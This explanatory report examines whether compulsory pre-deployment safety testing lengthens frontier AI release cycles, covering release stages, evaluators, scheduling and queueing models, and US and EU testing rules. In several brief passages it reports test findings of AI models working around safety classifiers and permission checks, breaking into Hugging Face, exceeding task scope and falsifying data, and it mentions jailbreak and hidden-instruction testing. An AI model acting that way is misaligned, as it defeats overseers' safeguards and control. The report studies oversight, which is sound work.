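# Does required pre-deployment testing lengthen frontier AI release cycles?

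## From finished training to public release: where testing happens

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models and release new ones to the public, often several times a year. Before each release, the company and a small number of outside organisations carry out pre-deployment testing to evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

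Outside testers have mostly had only days to test a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving them longer so they can design tests for the specific model and rerun the ones that fail, but concedes that this may delay releases. The length of the delay depends on when the tests happen between training and launch, because tests that run alongside other necessary work may not add any time.

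### The stages of a release

Training has two parts. In pretraining, a company trains a neural network on a very large body of text and other data until it is good at predicting what comes next. Engineers then turn the network into an assistant through post-training, which trains it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. Along the way they save checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. They also keep variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse.

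Testers can start on these early versions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company describes evaluating several snapshots during training and then making its final risk judgement from the release candidate together with the trend leading up to it. (Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic opens Mythos only to vetted people and organisations.)

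Staff usually get the model well before the public does, and this internal deployment doubles as a test. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before release, and the company cites that experience as its main reason for concluding that the model could not replace its research staff. Monitoring of the same internal use found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The company also gets ordinary work done with the model during this period. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer version helped engineers in prerelease testing complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

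Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines it by the privileged tasks a model carries out inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. The paper reserves "unreleased" for models available only, or almost only, to the developer. For release schedules, the relevant period is when a model is in use inside the company but unavailable to the public.

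Some safety tests happen even earlier. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recommended that companies, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it, and a period of restricted use before Astra models became more widely available inside the company as coding agents. It also paused internal workloads that did not comply.

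The larger round of safety tests overlaps with late training and internal use. For Mythos 5.1, the biology and chemistry experts who probed the model mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic considered representative. The company ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version. This division is practical because expert trials take people and preparation, while automated tests are easier to repeat at the end. Expert trials are meant to find the most a model could do for a determined attacker, and a slightly older version without refusals can show that reasonably well.

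External evaluators also often receive early checkpoints. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public statements about their access, using an AI model for the search and spot-checking the results. METR had a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. Testers can have access for longer than they spend testing. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version evaluators test early is rather different from the one the public gets.

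Meanwhile engineers build the safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring that flags misbehaviour, and rules about who may use which version. OpenAI modelled the monitoring for Astra's public launch on the system it was already running internally. Safeguard tests depend on the final checkpoint more than any other tests do, because a defence that worked on an earlier version may fail on the one that ships. At least one last round therefore has to wait for the release candidate and its finished safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks.

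The company then weighs the results and decides whether to launch. It sometimes presents them in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. The launch may be a staged release, which gives access to one group after another and ends in general availability, when everyone in the intended public can use the model. OpenAI opened Astra to some organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers over the following days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos never reaches general availability because Anthropic keeps the version with looser safeguards for vetted users.

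### What testers look for, and who they are

Cybersecurity tests check whether a model can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests of biological and chemical misuse, experts judge how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The exercise tested whether the teams could match leading experts.

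Autonomy tests check whether a model can complete long tasks without supervision, especially AI research. Tests for misaligned behaviour check whether it deceives its users, exceeds its permissions or evades oversight. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test robustness, testers try to break the safeguards with jailbreaks or with instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads.

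Companies do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and brought in specialist firms for some, such as Dyno Therapeutics for tests of biological sequence design.

METR concentrates on autonomy. For its external evaluation of Mythos 5.1, for example, METR received ten business days of access from Anthropic to the model with its reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a few tests of its own and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Apollo Research, another independent organisation, specialises in deception and related behaviour.

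Two government bodies also test frontier models. The first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and has renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow for evaluations before and after release. The second is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began building its evaluation team in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

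AISI and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* summarises their findings. AISI saw the model go beyond the stated scope of its task in a minority of cases, including in simulated supply-chain attacks. Apollo Research found that it falsified data much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Voluntary, promised and compulsory tests

CAISI's testing remains voluntary under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Much private evaluation also depends on agreements with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

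Companies run other tests because they have promised to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to regularly evaluating its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing its findings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to put safeguards on Astra even for use by its own staff. A company can rewrite such a policy, though doing so may hurt its reputation.

Legal duties are harder to escape. Anthropic says its models are subject to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice. The Code includes guidance on how much time outside evaluators should have.

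A single test may serve several of these purposes. Anthropic used largely the same set of evaluations to judge Mythos 5.1 against its own policy and against its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets its legal obligations. METR's contribution informed that judgement, but METR said explicitly that it had not tried to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

A legal requirement adds delay only where it makes a company test longer, or wait longer for an answer, than it otherwise would. This effect is hard to measure because evidence from the United States comes mostly from voluntary tests, which companies can often fit around a launch date. A compulsory test with a fixed minimum period would leave less room for that. The length of voluntary tests is therefore an uncertain guide to how long compulsory ones would take, and probably an underestimate.

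### Three meanings of "slower"

People who say that testing slows AI companies down may mean that a particular model reaches the public later. They may mean that the release interval, the time between one public frontier release and the same company's next, gets longer. Or they may mean that what the company can do internally with its best models grows more slowly.

The release lag is the time between a model being ready for use inside the company and its general public availability. Added delay is how much later the model is released because of testing. The release lag can be long even when testing adds little delay.

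*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available internally six months before its public release. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI spent six months before the release on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Some of that iteration would surely have happened without any testing, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because companies do not normally publish when they would have released a model without testing.

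Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and needs one month to prepare each launch. A new rule that adds a month of testing to every model could then delay each public release by a month without delaying anything else.

| Model | Ready for internal use | Public date without the rule | Public date with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 February | 1 March |
| B | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July |
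| C | 1 September | 1 October | 1 November |

Every public release comes a month later, so the release lag doubles from one month to two, but the release interval is still four months. The company's own staff get each model on the same day as before. If the rule took effect between models A and B, the public would see one five-month gap, from 1 February to 1 July, and then a return to four-month intervals.

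The example assumes that testing model A takes no people or computing power away from building model B. That may not hold. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations tie up company employees, who have to oversee them. If the same engineers had to do both jobs, model B would reach both the company's staff and the public later.

Internal progress can also slow when no finished model is waiting for release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A gate before internal use, like the one OpenAI built for Astra, can have a similar but smaller effect.

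If a rule delays only public release, the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Some models have no public release date to delay. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic referred to two models, separate from Mythos 5.1, that it has no plans to release publicly. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

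## When testing time becomes delay: the scheduling logic

Project planners have a standard way of working out whether a task delays a finish date: they list all the tasks, note which ones must wait for others, and find the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, calls this chain the "critical path". It determines the earliest date the whole programme can finish. Other tasks have float, or slack, which means they can slip by some number of days without moving the finish date.

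The finish date for a frontier model is its public launch. While evaluators test the model, engineers still have to build safeguards, finish post-training and get the servers ready. Testing delays the launch only if it continues after all the other work is done.

### A formula for added delay

Added delay = max(0, testing time − other work that can run alongside it) + time to fix what the tests find + retesting + waiting for a tester

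The "max" keeps the first term from going below zero, because a test that ends early does not bring the launch forward. "Other work" includes only tasks that the company has to do anyway and can do during the test.

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose an evaluator needs 28 days to test a model, and the company has 35 days of other work to finish at the same time. The test ends a week before the other work does, so it doesn't delay the release. If the test can't start until the final checkpoint is ready, and only 10 days of other work remain at that point, the same test delays the release by 18 days. If the model then fails, and the company needs 14 days to repair it and the evaluator needs 10 days to retest it, the release is delayed by another 24 days.

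| Example | Test | Other work alongside | Repair | Retest | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, model passes | 28 days | 35 days | none | none | 0 days |
| Final checkpoint needed, model passes | 28 days | 10 days | none | none | 18 days |
| Final checkpoint needed, model fails | 28 days | 10 days | 14 days | 10 days | 42 days |

The last three terms of the formula add their full value to the delay only when no slack is left. If the model in the first row had failed, the repair and retest would have used up the spare week first, then delayed the launch by 17 days.

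Time spent fixing a flaw found by an outside test counts as added delay only if the company would otherwise have launched with the flaw. If the company's own staff would have found and fixed it before launch, the test did not cause that delay.

A release may have to wait for more than one tester. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes putting federally funded research centres between the developers and the agencies that make the decision, and concedes that this would take extra time. The amount of extra time depends on whether the assessors work at the same time. If two assessors each need 15 days, testing takes 15 days when they work in parallel and 30 when one waits for the other.

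Slack can also disappear without any change to the test. If automation cut the 35 days of finishing work to 20, the 28-day test, which used to add nothing, would add 8 days. Speeding up the test reduces delay only until the test is as short as the other work. In the second row, where the other work takes 10 days, cutting the test from 28 days to 10 would remove the whole delay, and cutting it further would save no time.

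### Why a constant wait leaves the interval unchanged

As the earlier example of a model every four months showed, adding the same delay to every release does not lengthen the release interval for good. The interval depends on how often the company finishes a model and on whether the release lag is changing:

Release interval = time between finished models + change in lag since the last release

If a company finishes a model every 60 days, a new 30-day wait before release makes one gap between releases 90 days long. Each later model is delayed by the same 30 days, so releases are again 60 days apart.

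The public still gets each model 30 days later, which is half the time between releases if a new model comes out every 60 days. But the delay does not grow, and over several years the company releases almost as many models as it would have without the wait.

This changes if the company waits to start its next model until the last one ships. It might need the same engineers for both, or want to see how customers use one model before it trains the next. Each cycle then takes 90 days, with 60 days of development and 30 of waiting, so the company releases four models in 360 days instead of six. Frontier companies already use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so few are likely to work strictly in sequence. Some part of the next project may well have to wait, though.

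A very long wait can also reduce the number of releases. If the wait were 90 days, the second model would be ready on day 60, a month before the first one launched. The company might then drop the first model and launch only the better one.

### What happens when testers fall behind

The wait may not stay constant if many companies depend on the same testers. Suppose five companies each finish a model every 60 days, and each model takes one team 30 days to test. Together the companies need 150 team-days of testing every 60 days, or 2.5 teams on average.

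Two teams can supply only 120 tester-days every 60 days, so the backlog grows by 30 tester-days in each period. The teams would need 15 days to clear that, so each round of models waits about 15 days longer than the one before. After a year, the wait is about 90 days. The two teams can finish only four models every 60 days, so the interval between each of the five companies' releases also grows, to 75 days.

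A third team would stop the backlog from growing, but companies might still have to wait. If the models arrived evenly, one every 12 days, a team would always be free. If all five arrived on the same day, two would have to wait 30 days. For models that arrive at random and tests that vary widely around a 30-day average, the standard formula for a queue with several servers gives an average wait of about 42 days with three teams and 6 days with four. Those figures are probably too high, since real tests are likely to vary less and one company rarely finishes two models at once. Even so, companies will often have to wait if the testing body has barely more staff than the average load requires.

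A legal deadline can limit the wait, but it can also leave testing unfinished. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, within a period set by statute. If CAISI did not finish in time, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal provision by provision. In the two-team example, such a deadline would stop the wait from growing, but roughly one model in five would be released before its evaluation was complete.

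Khan objects that the requirement would constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. The proposal does avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release, which Khan considers a legitimate aim. Khan suggests instead matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. More funding would shorten the queue, whereas an extension would bring back some of the delay to releases.

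### How companies fit testing into a fixed window

A fixed testing period is easier to plan for than an open-ended one. The June 2026 order, for example, covers frontier models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. A company that knows this in advance can rearrange its other work, but most ways of doing so make the test results less informative about the model the public eventually gets.

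In the 18-day example, the company could shorten the delay by giving evaluators an early checkpoint 28 days before the final version was ready. They would finish the main test by the time the final version arrived, then repeat only the parts most likely to have changed. If the repeat tests took 12 days and ran alongside 10 days of other work, the delay would fall from 18 days to 2.

Engineers in other industries have studied this kind of overlap for decades. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, used electronic pagers and car doors to work out when it is worth starting one task before another has finished. They warned that careless overlapping can raise costs and make the product worse. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017), in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*, summarise the framework's two main variables.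 "Evolution" is how quickly the information from the first task settles, and "sensitivity" is how much work the second task needs when that information changes. Overlap is most useful when the information settles early and late changes require little extra work.

For AI, training is the first task and testing is the second. By these two measures, expert trials of a model's biological knowledge suit an early checkpoint much better than jailbreak tests do, because the model's refusals may keep changing until the last days before launch.

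Companies sometimes overlap tasks even when conditions are poor for it. Tahera and colleagues interviewed eight engineers at a British maker of diesel engines, where most changes came near the end of long tests and led to substantial redesign. The framework predicts that overlap may save no time in that situation. The company overlapped tasks anyway, because testing often overran and it needed a design to start ordering parts for the next stage. AI companies with a launch date to meet are under similar pressure.

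Sources disagree about how much testing an early checkpoint reduces the validity of the results. A former technical employee calls the practice bad, according to The Decoder, which draws on Financial Times reporting, while OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Either could be right about a particular release. Evaluators can check by testing more than one version, as the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio did with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, according to miclchen. If the results barely change between versions, they are more likely to hold for the final one.

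Some evaluators do get the final model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Testing the final model removes doubt about which model the results apply to, but it avoids delaying the release only if it finishes during the remaining launch work.

Testing could begin even earlier, during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, supports this. He argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. METR made a similar case in 2025 and also urged companies to forecast the capabilities of future models.

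Tests this early leave plenty of time before the public launch, although they can slow the company's internal work if staff must wait for them. The model is also still improving, which evaluators can allow for with a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale and could gain 15 points before launch, evaluators would have to act at 85. Some models that would have reached only 90 would then undergo unnecessary repairs or further tests, which could bring back part of the delay that early testing avoids.

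**Bundling updates.** A company can also test less often by combining two updates into one release, which needs one test instead of two and shortens the queue for busy testers. The second update comes out no sooner, because the combined release still has to wait for its own test. If the updates are 60 days apart, the first has to wait 60 days for the second to be finished, so bundling makes sense mainly when updates are close together. Bundling also makes each release a bigger jump from the last tested version, so old results are a poorer guide to the new model.

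One assessment can instead cover several releases. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it built on its earlier finding that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating on their own. It judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, with no critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR still took new measurements, and estimated that the model could complete half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

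This saves work as long as progress stays on trend. It becomes less safe when a company releases many small updates, because each may look minor compared with the previous one even if the last is far more capable than the model originally assessed. OpenAI's June proposal calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. To catch this cumulative change, the thresholds would have to be based on how much the model has changed since the last full test.

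Developers can also report an older model's results instead of running the same tests on the new one. According to The Decoder, o3-mini's safety report said that GPT-4o had succeeded at a biological task after fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) but gave no such results for newer models.

**Shrinking the test.** Evaluators may do less testing. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to test models when they used to get weeks. Researchers also often share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevent large evaluations before the launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to the fact that the system is voluntary. Evaluators need the companies' goodwill to get access, so they are in a weak position to ask for a later launch.

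Apollo Research, for example, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. As miclchen recounts, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without one.

Companies can make up for some of the lost time in two ways, though neither gives evaluators time to invent a new test. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators deeper access, such as to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which makes results less noisy and reduces the number of runs needed. Companies can also share more about the model so that evaluators understand it faster, though evaluators with very little time may be unable to read what they receive.

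### How to tell real delay from slack

Three dates would usually be enough to measure the delay that testing adds: when the final checkpoint was ready, when the other launch work ended and when the testers reported. If the testers reported before the other work ended, testing used only slack time. If a finished model with working safeguards was waiting only for their results, testing was on the critical path. Companies seldom publish all three dates, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs.

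One question is whether the release lag changes with the length of the test. A company with enough slack can extend a one-week test to three weeks and still launch on its usual timetable, whereas a company with none would launch about two weeks later. Extra testing days should not delay the launch until testing takes longer than the other remaining work, after which each extra day should delay it by a day.

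A launch soon after testing ends is much weaker evidence of delay. Companies often know their launch date when they arrange the tests, and may have chosen the testing period to fit it. A launch date that moved after testers found a flaw or an agency asked for more time would be better evidence. Even then, the company's explanation needs checking, because it could be convenient to blame a regulator for a delay caused by an unfinished product or a shortage of servers.

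The pattern over several releases can also help identify the cause. A single long gap after a new rule, followed by a return to the old interval, suggests a constant lag. If the interval stays longer, the lag may be steady because the company waits to ship each model before starting the next, or it may keep rising for every company in the queue because the testers have a growing backlog.

When a release date does not move, the schedule may have had slack, or the company or the evaluators may have cut the test short to meet the date. Telling these apart requires knowing how many runs the evaluators completed, how old the checkpoint they tested was, and whether they felt able to reach a conclusion.

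## How much time the rules set aside for testing

Two rules specify how long testers should have access to a frontier model before its release. US Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of government access, and the European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) as appropriate for most evaluations. Neither requires a company to hold back a finished model for that long, because the US arrangement is voluntary and the EU period can run while the company is still preparing its launch.

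California and New York require disclosure but impose no waiting period, and Congress has not passed a testing mandate. China requires companies to complete a filing before they open a service to the public, but the tests for that filing mostly concern prohibited content.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

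Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order allows access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave access only ten days before that release would still comply. The developer also chooses the planned release date, which determines when the 30 days begin.

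The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define the term. Suppose a developer gives the government a finished model on 1 March and releases it to partners on 31 March. If the partners then need two weeks to patch their systems, the public gets the model on 14 April, 44 days after the government did.

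The order sets no time limit on this partner stage and no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered, although a developer can avoid some of the wait for that decision by asking during training. Not all of the extra time would count as added delay, because companies sometimes stage releases for their own reasons.

The Next Web reports that an earlier draft, which Trump rejected on 21 May, proposed a mandatory 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Cutting the review by two-thirds, to 30 days, could reduce the release delay by more than two-thirds, because a company can do other launch work during the review. If that work takes 35 days, a 90-day review delays the launch by 55 days and a 30-day review doesn't delay it at all.

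Section 3 of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. It also does not describe what should happen if the government finds a serious problem during its 30 days.

The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises. Another section preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and in 2026 the government delayed both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so developers cannot assume that 30 days is the most the government will ask for.

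The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could instead be too short to identify the risks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

### The framework the White House finished in August

The order left most of the practical details to the voluntary framework, which was due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final. The White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them the next day. The official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government also had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

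The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case and says the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code publicly. If that is right, a company that publishes its model for anyone to download may face no review.

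The lawsuit has produced little information about timing. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they reveal very little. The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

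The refusal came with an index dated 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages. They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump rejected the version with the 90-day review.

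The other 28 records are more useful for judging delay. They are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld them to protect confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

So officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. A company may have to wait for that clearance as well as for the tests, and the index does not show how long clearance took. As of early November, nobody outside the government and the participating companies could check whether the framework keeps the order's 30 days, shortens them or adds steps.

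CAISI's testing agreements with companies are separate from the framework. The Congressional Research Service quotes terms from the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the quoted terms includes a number of days.

In late September, after meeting Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it centres on independent audits and internal controls, and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball mentions no testing period. Audits of a company's controls can happen at any time of year, so they need not delay a particular model.

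### The EU Code's 20 business days

The EU's rules have a firmer legal basis. Article 55(1) of the AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

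Companies can use the Code to show compliance with the Act, but signing it is not conclusive proof. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, so a company may meet the same duties another way.

An appendix to the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

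The example applies to every evaluation team, including the company's own, though people often describe it as a rule about outside testers. A later passage extends the same entitlement to external evaluators. Because it is an example, a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test that its staff had run many times. A new kind of test could need longer, since the Code ties the time to the risk, the method and how new the method is.

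The Code also doesn't require the 20 days to begin when training ends. A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Much of the 20 days can therefore overlap with other launch work, but the required safeguard tests have to come late.

A company can skip external evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship usually would not, because it is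 meant to be more capable.

The second exception applies when a company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a reasonable search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no one may go ahead, but it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A company that left this search until the model was finished could have to wait eight weeks, with 20 business days for the call and another 20 for the evaluator it found. The Code's instruction to search early should prevent this delay, and a company that uses the same evaluators for each release can avoid the problem altogether.

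Each company must have a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It then has five business days to give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This could affect the schedule for a company's first covered model, but the framework usually exists already for later ones.

The safety report on the individual model is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may hand in an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, which could be three weeks after the model's release. The company does not have to delay the release while officials read the report.

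The company itself decides whether to release a model, using criteria it set out in its framework. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The Code sets no time limit for this. A model that fails could easily be delayed for longer than the 20 days in Samwald and colleagues' example, because the company would need time to fix it as well as retest it.

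A company that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before it puts the change on the market. Smaller changes need no new assessment, so the effect on a company that updates its models every few weeks depends heavily on which changes it judges large enough to need one.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office can also demand technical documents, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

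The Office could use these powers to stop a particular model, but releases do not need its approval, and a company that hears nothing from it can launch as planned. The Code sets no standard review period for an intervention, so the length of any delay would depend on the case.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size can investigate selected models, but trying to examine every frontier release in depth would probably create a queue.

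The Act also governs only the EU market. A company that needed more time for its European assessment could launch in the United States first and delay only the European release. A company that preferred a single worldwide launch date would have to delay the release everywhere.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The larger companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

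The law imposes no waiting period, because a company can publish the report at launch. No state agency reviews the model before then. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Companies normally have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it.

SB 53 could still delay a release indirectly, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to run certain tests before launch, it may break the law by launching without them. The company chooses what to promise and can change it later, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

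New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets no testing period before release. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The Act now relies on published frameworks and reports, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

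Even the original prohibition set no fixed waiting period. It could have stopped a dangerous model indefinitely, but a company that judged its model safe would not have had to wait for the state to agree.

### Proposals for compulsory testing in Congress

Several proposals would go further than the June order. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as one bill that would require evaluation before deployment. That bill mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing, so it would not create a testing period for cyber or biological risks. The agency also mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would provide for security testing of frontier models.

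The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a testing mandate. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

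The bill does not limit how long an evaluation may last. Its effect on release dates would depend on what the department asked for and whether a developer could deploy during the evaluation. If officials insisted on finishing the evaluation before deployment, the delay would have no upper limit.

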